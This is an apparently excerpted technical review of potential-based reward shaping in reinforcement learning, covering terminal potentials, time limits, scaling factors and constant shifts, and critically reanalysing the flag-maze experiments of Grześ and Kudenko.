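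In 2010, Grześ proposed a different repair, setting the shaping reward of the final move to zero. He later found that this only moves the problem back by one state. For example, if each exit has a corridor cell in front of it, with potentials of 1000 and 10, then under the 2010 repair the agent earns 990 for entering the first corridor and loses none of it on leaving through the exit. The second corridor earns 9.9 on entry and 100 one move later, or 108.9 in total after discounting. With a terminal potential of zero, the last move from the first corridor has a shaping reward of −1000, or −990 after discounting, so the total is 0. The second corridor gives 9.9 + 0.99 × (100 − 10) = 99, which is also its value without shaping.

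Grześ showed that giving all goals the same nonzero potential also preserves the optimal policy in undiscounted tasks that always end at a goal, because shaping then changes every policy's return from a given start state by the same amount. With discounting, a positive goal potential would favour shorter episodes.

The flag maze has only one exit cell, but a state also includes the agent's flags, so there are up to 64 terminal states with different potentials. Neither the published algorithm of Grzes and Kudenko nor the 2010 version makes an exception for these states, and neither account of the experiments mentions a terminal potential of zero. The exit is in room D, so an agent that leaves with all six flags ends the episode in the plan state with step number 17. The agents therefore probably kept a potential of 17w at the end of a complete tour.

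If the plan had been correct, this would have done little harm. Every tour with six flags ends with the same potential, 17w, and no tour with fewer flags ends with a higher one. The leftover term therefore adds most to the tours that already have the highest reward.

If the plan is incomplete, a nonzero terminal potential could favour a worse tour. Suppose the planner is not told about flag B, and the plan otherwise keeps the same order. It then has 14 steps and ends with five flags, so an agent that follows it leaves with 500 and a potential of 14w. If the agent instead fetches flag B from hall B at step 8, it can't rejoin the plan, because it can't put the flag down. It leaves with 600 but, at least the first time, a potential of only 8w. In his 2010 experiments, Grześ set w to 600/18, or about 33, so the difference in potential is 200. Without discounting, this outweighs the 100 for the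 extra flag, and the five-flag tour would rank above the better one.

Efthymiadis and colleagues avoid this by setting the potential of all terminal states to zero, expressly to preserve the guarantee. With w = 1, an agent that leaves with all six flags receives 583 instead of 600 on its last move. The 17 it loses offsets shaping rewards it collected along the way.

A terminal potential of zero can still affect learning. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid in which stepping into lava ends the episode without a reward. One potential was the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Because the terminal potential was also 0 in the lava, an agent halfway to the goal received about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about 0.12 for a step towards the goal. For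 agents that could see a 7 by 7 area, 53.3% of episodes with this potential ended in lava during the first 500,000 training steps, compared with 22.5% without shaping.

Plan-based potentials are never negative, so the effect has the opposite sign. Ending an episode always subtracts the agent's current potential from its reward, whether it leaves with one flag or six. This discourages an agent that is well along the plan from leaving early, but it also reduces the reward for finishing the tour.

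### Episodes that stop at a time limit

Many experiments stop an episode after a fixed number of steps if the agent has not reached the goal. Grześ argued that the potential must be zero wherever an episode stops, even if the same state is not terminal in other episodes. Müller and Kudenko repeat this requirement for training episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) makes the same argument in terms of returns: if every episode stops after H steps, the shaped return includes the term γᴴΦ(s_H), which depends on the policy because the final state does.

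Whether the rule is right depends on how the learner updates its estimates at the time limit. Some learners treat the time limit as a real ending and count no reward after it. Others treat it as an interruption and add their estimate of the reward the agent would have gained by continuing, which is called bootstrapping at the time limit.

Suppose the limit is reached just as the agent moves between two cells of hall A at step 12, with w = 1. Without shaping, carrying on from the new cell would be worth 400. Shaping lowers all values in hall A by 12, so the learner's estimate for the new cell is 388. The value of the move should be 0.99 × 400 − 12 = 384 if the task carries on, and 0 − 12 = −12 if it really ends. The learner's update aims for one of these four values:

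| Treatment of the time limit | Potential 12 kept | Potential set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption: learner adds 0.99 × 388 | 384.00 (correct) | 372.12 |
| Real ending: learner adds nothing | −0.12 | −12.00 (correct) |

The rule is therefore correct for learners that treat the time limit as an ending, but it introduces an error for learners that bootstrap there. Grześ assumes that the value of the final state is zero, as do Müller and Kudenko, but that assumption does not hold for a learner that bootstraps at the limit. Such a learner's estimate for the next state already has the potential subtracted, so the shaping reward has to add it back.

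In their experiments, Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to zero at the goal and in lava, but compute it as usual when an episode reaches its limit of 324 steps. Their agents used PPO, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm in which one network chooses actions and another estimates values. They show that shaping does not change the errors from which PPO learns if the value network adjusts its estimates to offset the potential. This result also requires correct bootstrapping at the time limit, zero potential at true endings and rewards that have not been rescaled. They rescaled the rewards in training, so the result held only approximately for their agents.

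They also calculated that, if one compares the returns of episodes that stop at the limit, the leftover term is at most γ³²⁴, or about 4%, of the largest potential when γ = 0.99. The term grows as the limit gets shorter. With a limit of 50 moves, the agent would keep about 61% of the final potential. With γ = 1, as in the 2010 experiments on optimistic exploration, the agent would keep all of it.

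## How large the potentials should be

The step numbers in the flag maze run from 0 to 17, while a complete tour earns a reward of 600. The scaling factor w multiplies the step numbers to make them comparable with that reward. A larger w gives the agent a stronger incentive to follow the plan, but if w is too large, the agent may avoid the goal.

### Choosing the scaling factor

Efthymiadis and colleagues use the rule

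w = maximum reward / number of steps in the plan

The highest potential is then about equal to the largest reward in the task, however long the plan is. They chose this rule to compare plans fairly. One of their examples compares a nine-step plan that includes a nonexistent flag with the corrected four-step plan. If the maximum reward is 100, a step is worth about 11 in the first plan and 25 in the second, but completing either plan raises the potential by 100. If both plans had the same w, the longer one would have more than twice as much influence on the agent simply because it is longer.

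If nobody knows the maximum reward, they suggest finding w by experiment or basing it on how much the designer trusts the plan.

Grześ had already scaled potentials this way in 2010. Besides plan-based shaping, he tested goal-count shaping, where the potential depends on the number of flags collected, and combined shaping, which adds the flag count to the step number.

| Shaping | Scaling factor w | Highest potential | Last move with six flags, terminal potential zero |
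|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-based | 600/18 ≈ 33.3 | 17 × 33.3 ≈ 567 | 600 − 567 = 33 |
| Goal-count | 600/6 = 100 | 6 × 100 = 600 | 600 − 600 = 0 |
| Combined | 600/24 = 25 | 23 × 25 = 575 | 600 − 575 = 25 |

The last column assumes a terminal potential of zero, which Grześ recommended only later. An agent leaving from step 17 then loses all its potential, so its last move yields a reward of 33 instead of 600. The 33 results from dividing by 18, the number of plan states, as Grześ did. Dividing by the 17 actions would raise the highest potential to 600 and reduce the reward for the last move to zero.

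If w were twice as large, the potential at step 17 would be 1,133, and leaving with all six flags would give a reward of 600 − 1,133 = −533. Leaving would still be the best policy, because the discounted waiting penalties for staying forever would add up to 1,133. But as with the missing doorway in room E, the agent takes the whole loss from leaving in a single move and the loss from staying only a little at a time, so if its table starts at 0, it will avoid the exit for a long time.

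Müller and Kudenko derive a general upper limit from this problem. If all Q-values start at 0, the potential next to the goal must be smaller than the reward for reaching it. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), they apply this limit to simulated robot arms. They asked an AI model that can interpret images which of two camera pictures was closer to the goal, and trained a potential function on its answers. They capped the potential at 0.9 because the goal reward was 1, so a final move into the goal would still earn at least 0.1. However, their test episodes did not end at the goal. The arm earned 1 for every time step in which the object was in place, until the time limit, so these tests provide little evidence about the upper limit on the potential.

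The flag maze also has several possible final rewards, and the limit covers only the largest. Suppose an agent abandons the plan at step 8 with three flags, picks up flag D and leaves. With w = 600/18 and a terminal potential of zero, its last move gives a shaped reward of 400 − 267 = 133, four times that of the last move of a complete tour. The complete tour is still better overall because it includes nine further plan steps, each adding about 33 before discounting. Early in learning, though, the table may not yet reflect those later rewards.

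### How much the scale matters

Under pessimistic exploration, Grześ got the same results over a wide range of values for w. This is expected early in learning, because all Q-values start at 0 and the agent gets only shaping rewards until it first reaches the exit. During that time, doubling w doubles every Q-value, so the order of the actions stays the same and, given the same random choices, the agent would behave the same way. The size of w can matter only once the exit reward has changed a Q-value.

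Under optimistic exploration, w = 1 brought only a small improvement, so Grześ tried higher values and settled on 600/18. With w = 1, the shaping reward for completing a plan step cancels the cost of the move, so the total reward is −1 + 1 = 0. The estimate for that move stays at its starting value of 600, the same as for actions the agent has not tried. With w = 600/18, the total reward is about 32 and the estimate rises to about 603, so the agent prefers that move to the untried ones.

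Grześ studied scale more systematically in other tasks, using a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal. He multiplied the shaping reward by factors between 0.1 and 10,000, which has the same effect as changing w. Each move gave a reward of −1, and he did not discount rewards.

- In a chain of 64 states, where distance is an almost perfect guide, factors below 1 slowed learning and factors above 1 sped it up. Even 10,000 did no harm.
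- In a 25 by 25 maze, where the distance ignored the walls, a factor of 2 worked best, and higher factors made learning worse.
- In a maze of 3,456 cells with a dead end on the side nearest the goal, factors of 50 and 100 made the first episodes very long. With a factor of 10,000, the agent did not reach the goal in a reasonable time.

A potential that is slightly too large can help even when it is inaccurate, but a very large one makes it hard for the agent to recover from its errors. Grześ suggested 2 as a practical value, but this does not carry over directly to plans because he measured distance in cells, and one plan step may take a dozen moves.

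### Which moves should pay

Changing w never turns a positive shaping reward into a negative one. The sign depends on γ and on whether the potentials lie above or below zero, as Grzes and Kudenko (2009) explain in *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. For two states with Φ(s) < Φ(s′), they want shaping to meet three conditions:

- Progress from s to s′ should not cost anything: γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) ≥ 0.
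- Moving back from s′ to s should not pay: γΦ(s) − Φ(s′) ≤ 0.
- Waiting in s should not pay: γΦ(s) − Φ(s) ≤ 0.

Without discounting, every potential meets all three. With γ below 1, a positive potential, which counts up from 0 at the start, may violate the first. A negative potential, which rises to 0 at the goal, violates the third and may violate the second. Grześ's thesis includes the example of a chain with 16 moves from start to goal and γ = 0.9:

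| Shaping reward | At the start, positive (0 and 1) | At the start, negative (−16 and −15) | At the goal, positive (15 and 16) | At the goal, negative (−1 and 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.9 | 2.5 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| Back | −1.0 | 0.6 | −2.5 | −0.9 |
| Waiting in the lower state | 0.0 | 1.6 | −1.5 | 0.1 |

With the negative potential, an agent at the start receives a positive shaping reward whatever it does. The positive potential can penalize an agent even when it moves toward the goal, because progress from step n to step n + 1 is rewarded only while n is below γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99.

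Plan-based potentials are positive. With γ = 0.99, all 17 steps in the flag maze earn a positive shaping reward, but with γ = 0.9 the last seven would bring a penalty, whatever the value of w. Much longer plans have the same problem even at γ = 0.99.

Grześ tested both kinds of potential on chains of different lengths with γ = 0.95. When each move cost 1, the negative potential worked better than the positive one on a chain of 32 states. But on 40 states, episodes started to get longer again after about 200 episodes, and on longer chains some episodes ran to millions of moves without finishing. The shaping formula predicts this breakdown quite precisely. When an agent n moves from the goal steps back, it receives a shaping reward of 0.05n − 0.95, which exceeds the cost of the move if n is above 39. The agent can then gain reward by moving back and forth far from the goal. These gains raise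 the entries for such moves above the starting value of 0, so the agent prefers these moves to actions it has never tried.

When the only reward was 1 at the goal, a step back had a positive total reward for n above 19, and the negative potential failed on chains of 32 states or more. With higher initial Q-values, the agent reached the goal again. The positive potential never produced such loops in these chains, but on 128 states it helped only at first, and the agent later did much worse than one without shaping.

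Grześ tried cancelling the shaping reward for waiting, but this did not cure the loops with the negative potential, and it created new ones with the positive potential. The waiting penalty keeps the estimate for a useless action from rising. Without it, bumping into a wall has no reward, so if that action has a Q-value of −1, the update target is 0.95 × (−1) = −0.95, which is higher.

Grześ also tried leaving γ out of the formula, so that the shaping reward was Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Positive and negative potentials then worked equally well, and both agents learned the chain of 128 states. However, the 1999 guarantee no longer applies without γ. In the flag maze with w = 1,200/18 and a terminal potential of zero, an agent at step 17 would lose 533 by leaving and nothing by waiting, so the best policy in the shaped task would be to stay forever. Grześ accepted such risks for large problems, where finding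 a good policy quickly may be better than never finding the optimal one.

### Initial Q-values and ordinary rewards

The three conditions compare the shaping reward with zero. Müller and Kudenko point out that a learner compares it with something else. Suppose every entry starts at Q₀ and an ordinary move, one that does not end the episode, has an environment reward of r. On the first update, Q-learning replaces part of Q₀ with the new estimate r + F + γQ₀. The entry rises only if that estimate is larger than Q₀, which means

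r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

The conditions for useful shaping therefore become:

- progress: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀
- moving back: r + γΦ(s) − Φ(s′) < (1 − γ)Q₀
- waiting: r + γΦ(s) − Φ(s) ≤ (1 − γ)Q₀

In the pessimistic flag-maze experiments, both r and Q₀ were 0, so these are almost the same as the 2009 conditions. In the optimistic experiments, r was −1 and γ was 1, so progress counted as good only if −1 + w was above 0, and the choice w = 1 falls on that boundary.

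Large starting values matter more when there is discounting. With γ = 0.99, Q₀ = 600 and no penalty per move, a shaping reward has to exceed 6 before the agent treats a move as promising. The first plan step gives a reward of 0.99w and the last gives 0.83w, so w would have to exceed about 7.2 for every step's reward to be above 6.

Müller and Kudenko leave Q₀ as it is and add the same constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state. The shaping reward for an ordinary move becomes

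γ(Φ(s′) + c) − (Φ(s) + c) = F + (γ − 1)c

so all such rewards change by (γ − 1)c. The two potentials in the chain example differ by 16, for instance, so each shaping reward in the table is 1.6 lower with the positive potential than with the negative one. To change the rewards by a chosen amount b, one needs c = b/(γ − 1). Müller and Kudenko choose

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

With this choice, the conditions no longer depend on r or Q₀. Progress through the plan raises a move's Q-value if F is positive, as in the 2009 analysis.

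Substituting b into the formula for c gives Q₀ + c = r/(1 − γ), which is the return from making ordinary moves forever. By Wiewiora's equivalence between potentials and starting values, an agent with the shifted potential therefore learns as if every entry started at this return plus the original potential. When r is 0 or negative, this is a form of pessimistic exploration. If Grześ's experiments had used discounting, the shift would have undone their optimistic starting values, which is a disadvantage if the designer chose those values to make the agent explore thoroughly.

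Other researchers had already used constant rewards for a similar purpose. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes dividing all rewards by the first one the agent receives and then adding γ − 1, a small negative number, to each. A value function that starts at 0 then becomes optimistic. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) showed more generally that adding a constant to all rewards has the same effect as changing the starting values. A positive constant makes the agent more conservative, because actions it has not tried look worse than those it has.

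Adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy when episodes end, as the 2014 paper warned. If each move carries an extra penalty of 1 − γ, the agent can avoid further penalties by ending the episode early. Setting the terminal potential to zero removes this incentive. With a constant potential of 1 in all other states, each move before the last still carries a penalty of 1 − γ, but the last carries a penalty of 1, equal to the total discounted penalty for continuing forever. Müller and Kudenko note that Sun and colleagues did not include this correction.

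### Tests of the shift

Müller and Kudenko tested the shift with Q-learning on a 25 by 25 grid. The agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one, and the potential depended on the exact number of moves to the goal. They raised it exponentially, a method designed for longer plans. With γ = 0.95, they tried three starting values and two kinds of reward. The right amounts b, with the corresponding constants c in brackets, were:

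| Environment reward | Q₀ = −1 | Q₀ = 0 | Q₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, otherwise 0 | −0.05 (1) | 0 (0) | 0.05 (−1) |
| −1 for every move | 0.95 (−19) | 1 (−20) | 1.05 (−21) |

With a reward only at the goal, the agent quickly found the optimal policy when b matched the starting value. With every other value of b tested, it failed to find that policy within 250,000 training steps. A difference of only 0.05 per move was enough to cause this failure, even with a perfect guide.

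When every move carried a penalty of 1, again only the matching b improved learning, but it worked less reliably. In some of the five runs the agent learned very quickly, and in others it did not learn at all.

Müller and Kudenko also tested the shift with a deep network, DQN, in two standard control tasks with γ = 0.99, running each setting ten times. The network's starting values are not known exactly, but in untrained networks they mostly lay between −1 and 1. Values in that range change the right b by at most 0.01 at this γ, so they adjusted only for the ordinary reward.

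In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and each step gives a reward of −1. The potential was the car's speed, which is only a rough guide to progress because the car must slow down each time it reverses direction. Only b = 0 and b = 1 led to policies that solved the task reliably, and b = 1, the value given by the formula, led to the best ones.

In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 for every step. The potential was higher the closer the pole was to vertical. The formula recommends b = −1. Agents with b at or below 0 learned faster and reached better policies than agents without shaping, with little difference between the values. Agents with b above 0 scored close to zero throughout. The sign of b mattered, but this test supports the exact formula less well than Mountain Car does.

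### Where the shift fails

The constant shift c cannot apply to terminal states, because their potential must stay at zero. The agent therefore receives an extra reward of −c when an episode ends. In the grid with a reward of −1 per move and Q₀ = 0, c is −20, so the agent receives an extra 20 at the end of every episode, whether or not it has reached the goal.

Müller and Kudenko stopped episodes after 250 moves and set the potential to zero there too, which explains the unreliable runs. Some agents then kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had run out of time. A learner that bootstraps at the time limit and keeps the ordinary potential there should not have this problem.

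The same effect probably explains the poor scores in Cart Pole. With b = 1 and γ = 0.99, c is −100, so letting the pole fall immediately gives the agent an extra reward of 100. Balancing the pole for long enough would be worth more, but the agent has to learn this first.

Müller and Kudenko also give conditions for the last move. Reaching the goal should raise the entry for that move, and ending anywhere else should lower it. If Q₀ is 0 and the goal reward is r_g, this requires

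r < Φ(s) < r_g

for any state s from which the episode can end. For other starting values, they subtract (1 − γ)Q₀ from both limits. Since there is no further value to add after the last move, it seems more accurate to subtract Q₀ itself.

No potential can meet both limits if the reward for reaching the goal is no greater than the reward for an ordinary move, as in the grid where every move has a reward of −1. A larger w cannot replace the shift, because scaling can increase the reward for progress relative to Q₀ only until the potential reaches the goal reward.

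Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a constant shift with PPO on a 9 by 9 grid with a wall and one opening. Their original potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, based on the shortest path. With a 5 by 5 view, three of ten agents never learned the task and looped until time ran out. In these runs, episodes that timed out earned more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14), so rewards for waiting seemed a likely cause of the failures.

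They added 1 to the potential so that waiting was penalized instead. Two of the ten agents with shaping still never learned, while all ten without it did. For the eight that learned, timeouts now earned less than successful episodes, but loops were about as common as before. With so few runs, the drop from three failures to two means little. The cause of the loops remains unknown.

The shift also weakened the reward at the goal. The shortest path has 12 moves, so the potential one cell from the goal was 1 − 1/12, or about 0.92. The goal reward was 1 − 0.9 × (steps/324), which falls below 0.92 after 30 steps, so an agent that took longer was punished for its final move into the goal. This may be one reason why more agents did poorly with the shifted potential. After 500,000 training steps, five of the ten agents with the shifted potential still succeeded in fewer than 5% of training episodes,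 compared with three of ten with the original potential.

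## The original experiments with a correct plan

Grześ and Kudenko tested plan-based shaping in the flag maze in 2008, and Grześ extended the tests in 2010. Their main experiments used the most favourable conditions for the method: the planner had a complete and correct description of the maze, and its 17-action plan matched the best possible tour. They compared plan-based shaping with learning without shaping and with three other potential functions.

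### The competing potentials

Goal-count shaping is the simplest of the three, because a designer can write down its potential without a planner or a map. With w = 1 and γ = 0.99, collecting the first flag adds a shaping reward of 0.99 and collecting the sixth adds 0.94, whichever flags they are. Grzes and Kudenko call this a "nearest flag" heuristic. Like a travelling salesman who always goes to the nearest unvisited town, an agent that follows it can take a needlessly long route. Another drawback in this maze is that flag D is in the same room as the exit but is rewarded as much as any other flag.

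In combined shaping, the potential is w × (step number + number of flags taken). Taking a flag in the planned order raises the potential by 2w, and going through a doorway on the plan raises it by w. Taking a flag out of order still raises it by at least w. Grzes and Kudenko expected that including the flag count would weaken the guidance from a correct plan but help when the plan was wrong.

*Automatic shaping and decomposition of reward functions* (Marthi, 2007) introduced abstract-MDP shaping, a way to learn a shaping reward when a designer supplies abstract states and abstract actions. The program first learns what the abstract actions do, then solves the resulting abstract MDP and uses the value of each abstract state as the potential of all the low-level states it covers. Grzes and Kudenko skipped the learning phase. They assumed that every abstract action always works, and took the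 possible moves between abstract states from the same facts about doorways and flags that they gave to the STRIPS planner.

To solve the abstract MDP, they listed all 448 abstract states in a table and used value iteration, which repeatedly applies the following update to every state z:

Vₖ₊₁(z) = max [R(z, z′) + γVₖ(z′)]

The maximum runs over all abstract states z′ that one action can reach from z. Grześ used a goal reward of 100 and a discount factor of 0.98 for this calculation. If the goal state keeps a value of 100 and every other state starts at 0, states one action away from the goal have a value of 98 after one round of updates. After two rounds, states two actions away have a value of about 96. The values stop changing after 18 rounds, because no abstract state is more than 18 actions from the goal.

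The starting state, 17 actions from the goal, ends up with a value of about 70.9. Grzes and Kudenko wanted neighbouring states to differ by about 1, as they do in plan-based shaping, so that the two methods would be easier to compare. With the 2010 settings, the difference is about 1.4 near the start and 2 near the goal.

The potentials reward an agent differently from its first moves. The following table gives the shaping rewards for w = 1 and γ = 0.99, for an agent that has just started learning:

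| Move | Plan-based | Goal-count | Combined | Abstract-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bump into a wall in hall A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Hall A to hall B | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Hall A to room A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Hall A to room D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.11 |
| Take flag D as the first flag | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

Hall B and room A are both sensible first destinations, since each is the first stop in some of the 16 shortest plans. Abstract-MDP shaping rewards both moves, whereas plan-based shaping rewards only the one in the plan that the planner happened to return. Abstract-MDP shaping is also the only method that penalizes going to room D straight away, because the agent will have to come back there at the end.

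However, the abstract-MDP potentials are high from the start, so the waiting penalty is also high. The penalty for an ordinary move within hall A is about as large as the reward for passing through the right doorway. By Wiewiora's equivalence, these high potentials act like high starting values, which makes a pessimistic learner behave more like an optimistic one.

The penalty may have been even larger in 2010, when Grześ also used the scaling factor 600/18 for abstract-MDP shaping. Applied to values of up to 100, this factor would give potentials of up to 3,333, more than five times the highest reward in the maze. He may have rescaled the values first, since he justified the factor by citing a highest value of 600.

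### Parameters and number of episodes

The 2008 experiments paired two learning algorithms, SARSA and DynaQ, with the five options: no shaping, plan-based, goal-count, combined and abstract-MDP shaping. Grzes and Kudenko ran each pairing ten times and plotted the average. All runs used the learning settings given in the background section, with ε falling from 0.3 to 0.01.

The number of episodes per experiment is unclear. The text of the 2008 paper gives 10⁵, but its reward graphs end at 10,000. The workshop version by Grzes and Kudenko has the same mismatch. Either the text has the wrong exponent, or the graphs show only the first tenth of each run.

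The length of the run affects how to read the results, because ε depends on it. In a run of 10,000 episodes, ε has fallen to 0.01 by the right-hand edge of the graph, so the curve there shows roughly what the agent has learned. In a run of 100,000 episodes, ε would still be 0.27 at that point, so the agent would make more than a quarter of its moves at random and earn visibly less than it could by following its policy. Grześ's 2010 account gives 10,000 episodes for the SARSA experiments with these settings, so that number is probably right.

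The reward axis ends at 350, although a tour with six flags earns 600, so the plotted reward is presumably discounted. Efthymiadis and colleagues say that their later graphs for the same maze show discounted reward. The scales of the 2008 and 2010 graphs suggest that the best tour takes 60 to 70 moves. With 65 moves, its discounted reward would be about 315, compared with less than 100 for the short route with one flag.

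### Results with SARSA

Without shaping, SARSA settled on the short one-flag route in all ten runs. It learned to collect all six flags only with plan-based and combined shaping, and even then not in every run. Grzes and Kudenko do not say how many runs succeeded. Abstract-MDP shaping did worse than plan-based shaping and also worse than less informed methods. This was unexpected, since a policy that follows the abstract MDP's values from the start passes through the same abstract states as the plan.

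Grzes and Kudenko do not explain why some runs with a correct plan failed, but the size of the rewards may be part of the reason. With w = 1, the 17 advances along the plan earn about 15 in total before discounting, while leaving with flag D earns 100. If the agent finds the exit before it gets far along the plan, the entries for the short route can grow larger than those for the plan's first steps. The agent then gets stuck on the short route, as an agent without shaping does.

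But this can't be the whole explanation, because the scaling factor made little difference in the pessimistic runs of 2010. With w = 600/18, four steps of the plan yield more reward than the short route.

Grześ also points out that SARSA is guaranteed to find the optimal policy eventually, with or without shaping, so all five curves should in theory meet if training never stopped. He ended the runs once most methods' results were fairly constant. The experiment therefore compares how well the agents explore in the first 10,000 episodes.

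### Which states the agents visited

To find out why abstract-MDP shaping did so badly, Grzes and Kudenko counted the states that SARSA visited in a single run with each method:

| | Plan-based | Abstract-MDP | Possible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract states visited | 106 (24%) | 202 (45%) | 448 |
| Low-level states visited | 3,141 (21%) | 6,876 (46%) | 14,976 |

They also plotted how often the agents entered each abstract state during the first 50 episodes. It isn't clear whether the totals in the table cover the same 50 episodes or the whole run.

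With plan-based shaping, the agent entered the plan states most often, followed by states next to them. With abstract-MDP shaping, it seldom entered the states on the best tour. Grzes and Kudenko concluded that the agent had tried too many promising paths to learn any of them quickly, and so came to favor the short route. The high waiting penalty may also have contributed.

The counts also show that the agent explored outside the plan. The plan has only 18 abstract states, so at least 88 of the 106 that the agent visited were not in it. This fits the rule for off-plan states, which does not penalize the agent for leaving the plan.

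Grześ stored Q-values in a hash table that added entries only when they were needed, so visiting fewer states saved memory. With eight actions per state, 3,141 states need at most 25,128 entries, compared with 55,008 for 6,876 states. He expected this saving to matter more in larger problems, where a table of all states would not fit in memory.

The plan-based agent's visits were concentrated along the best tour, which is more informative than its low count, because an agent that went straight to flag D and left would also visit very few states. However, the comparison uses one run per method, and the successful runs may have looked different from the failed ones. The 2010 account repeats the same counts, so it does not provide a second measurement.

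### Results with DynaQ

DynaQ did much better in the maze. It collected 5.4 of the six flags on average without shaping, and all six in all ten runs with plan-based or combined shaping. For almost all of training, reward rose fastest with plan-based, combined and abstract-MDP shaping, even though abstract-MDP shaping had failed with SARSA.

DynaQ does better because it stores the result of each move and reuses it for extra updates. After a single lucky tour with six flags, SARSA has raised only its value estimate for the last move. DynaQ can replay the stored moves, so the increase spreads back along the route, one move at a time, without the agent going there again. Each move in the maze always has the same result, so DynaQ can predict it correctly after the agent has tried it once.

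Replaying moves also makes the agent less likely to get stuck on the short route. Without shaping, it still needs luck to complete a long tour the first time, but it no longer needs the same luck again. This leaves less for shaping to improve. An average of 5.4 flags over ten runs is 54 flags in total, only six fewer than the maximum.

Grzes and Kudenko give only the average, so we can't tell how those six missing flags were spread across the ten runs. If six runs each missed one flag, unshaped DynaQ often failed to find the best tour. If two runs ended with three flags each and the other eight with six, it usually succeeded.

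They also do not report how many simulated updates DynaQ made after each real move. Grześ later noted that DynaQ behaves much like SARSA with few updates, but comes close to algorithms that explore thoroughly with many updates and high starting values. Without this number, it is therefore hard to repeat the experiment or tell how general the result is. The 2008 paper's conclusion that shaping "always speeds up learning" in model-based methods is based on this one algorithm and maze.

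### Optimistic exploration

In 2010, Grześ also ran SARSA with the optimistic settings described earlier: a reward of −1 per move, no discounting and starting values of 600. The agent without shaping learned to collect all six flags, but very slowly. It learned much faster with each of the four kinds of shaping.

Without shaping, the agent learns slowly because of the starting values. Trying an ordinary move for the first time lowers its entry only from 600 to 599.9. The best tour earns about 535, so the agent has to lower many entries, a little at a time, before that tour stands out. Shaping shortens this search by raising the entries for some moves above 600.

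High starting values also keep the agent from learning to leave too early, the problem that ruins pessimistic exploration. If an agent without shaping leaves with one flag, its reward for the last move is 99, and the entry for that move falls from 600 to about 550. The move is then the least attractive action in that cell, whereas the same experience under pessimistic exploration makes it the most attractive. This is probably why even goal-count shaping works well with optimistic exploration, where it only has to speed up the search and not keep the agent away from the exit.

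At the end of training, plan-based and combined shaping gave the best results, and the agent without shaping had caught up with them by then. Abstract-MDP shaping was slightly worse. Goal-count shaping led to a poorer policy, which Grześ had expected because this method favours the nearest flag.

These differences were small. Grześ plotted the final results on a scale from 470 to 540, and one missing flag would lower the reward by up to 100. The agent with goal-count shaping therefore probably collected all the flags in most episodes but took a longer route. This shaping does not change which policy is optimal, provided the terminal potential is zero, but 100,000 episodes were not enough to correct the route.

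Grześ concluded that the quality of the potential matters less under optimistic exploration if the aim is to learn a reasonable policy quickly. Plan-based shaping helped most clearly under pessimistic exploration. He considered pessimistic exploration more important for large problems, where an agent cannot try everything and a neural network may not keep its high starting values for long.

The discount factor also changed, which makes the two sets of results harder to compare. With γ = 1 there is no waiting penalty, so the high abstract-MDP potentials no longer penalize ordinary moves. Part of the improvement in abstract-MDP shaping may come from this change rather than from optimistic exploration.

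### How much ten runs can show

Ten runs are enough to show that unshaped SARSA has a serious problem in this maze. If each run had a one-in-four chance of learning to collect more than one flag, ten failures in a row would occur only about 6% of the time. By the same calculation, ten successes in ten runs make a true success rate below 75% unlikely for DynaQ with plan-based shaping, but they do not rule out occasional failures.

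A small sample can easily miss such failures. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a deep learning agent that did very badly in about 5% of its runs on a simple task. A sample of ten runs would include none of these about 60% of the time, making the agent look more reliable than it is. According to the paper, five runs are almost never enough for strong claims, and even 30 can be too few if results are heavily skewed.

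The missing number of successes matters for SARSA with plan-based shaping. If five of its ten runs had collected all six flags and none of the unshaped runs had, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. With four successes, it would be about 9%. The average curves don't show how many runs succeeded, because a few excellent runs and many failures can have the same average as ten mediocre runs.

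This experiment can't detect smaller differences, such as the one between plan-based and combined shaping. Grześ added error bars in 2010, but they show the standard error, which *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* advises against because it corresponds to a low-confidence interval. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, recommends at least 100 runs per algorithm and environment before trusting confidence intervals computed by resampling the results.

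The runs differed only in the agent's random choices. The layout, the starting cell and the effects of the moves were always the same, and every agent within a condition started with the same table. The runs therefore measure how much an agent's success depends on luck in exploring this maze, and more runs would not show whether the results hold in other mazes.

Grzes and Kudenko argue that the maze represents any task with a clear abstract goal and several ways of reaching it that earn different rewards. The experiment does not test this claim because it does not vary these features. For instance, placing the exit far from the start would make the one-flag route harder to find and might reduce the advantage of plan-based shaping.

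Later tests did not fill this gap. Efthymiadis and colleagues used the same map and again ran each experiment ten times, for 50,000 episodes. They limited the agent to four directions and added eligibility traces, which let each reward correct several recent entries at once. They compared agents with faulty plans to an agent with a correct plan but did not include an agent without shaping, so their results cannot confirm the main comparison of 2008.

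The low ranking of abstract-MDP shaping has the weakest support. It came from a single maze, but *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024), a survey, presents it as a general result without mentioning this. In *Knowledge Revision for Reinforcement Learning with Abstract MDPs*, Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2014) reported that the two methods performed similarly in a flag maze when agents started with faulty knowledge and could correct it.

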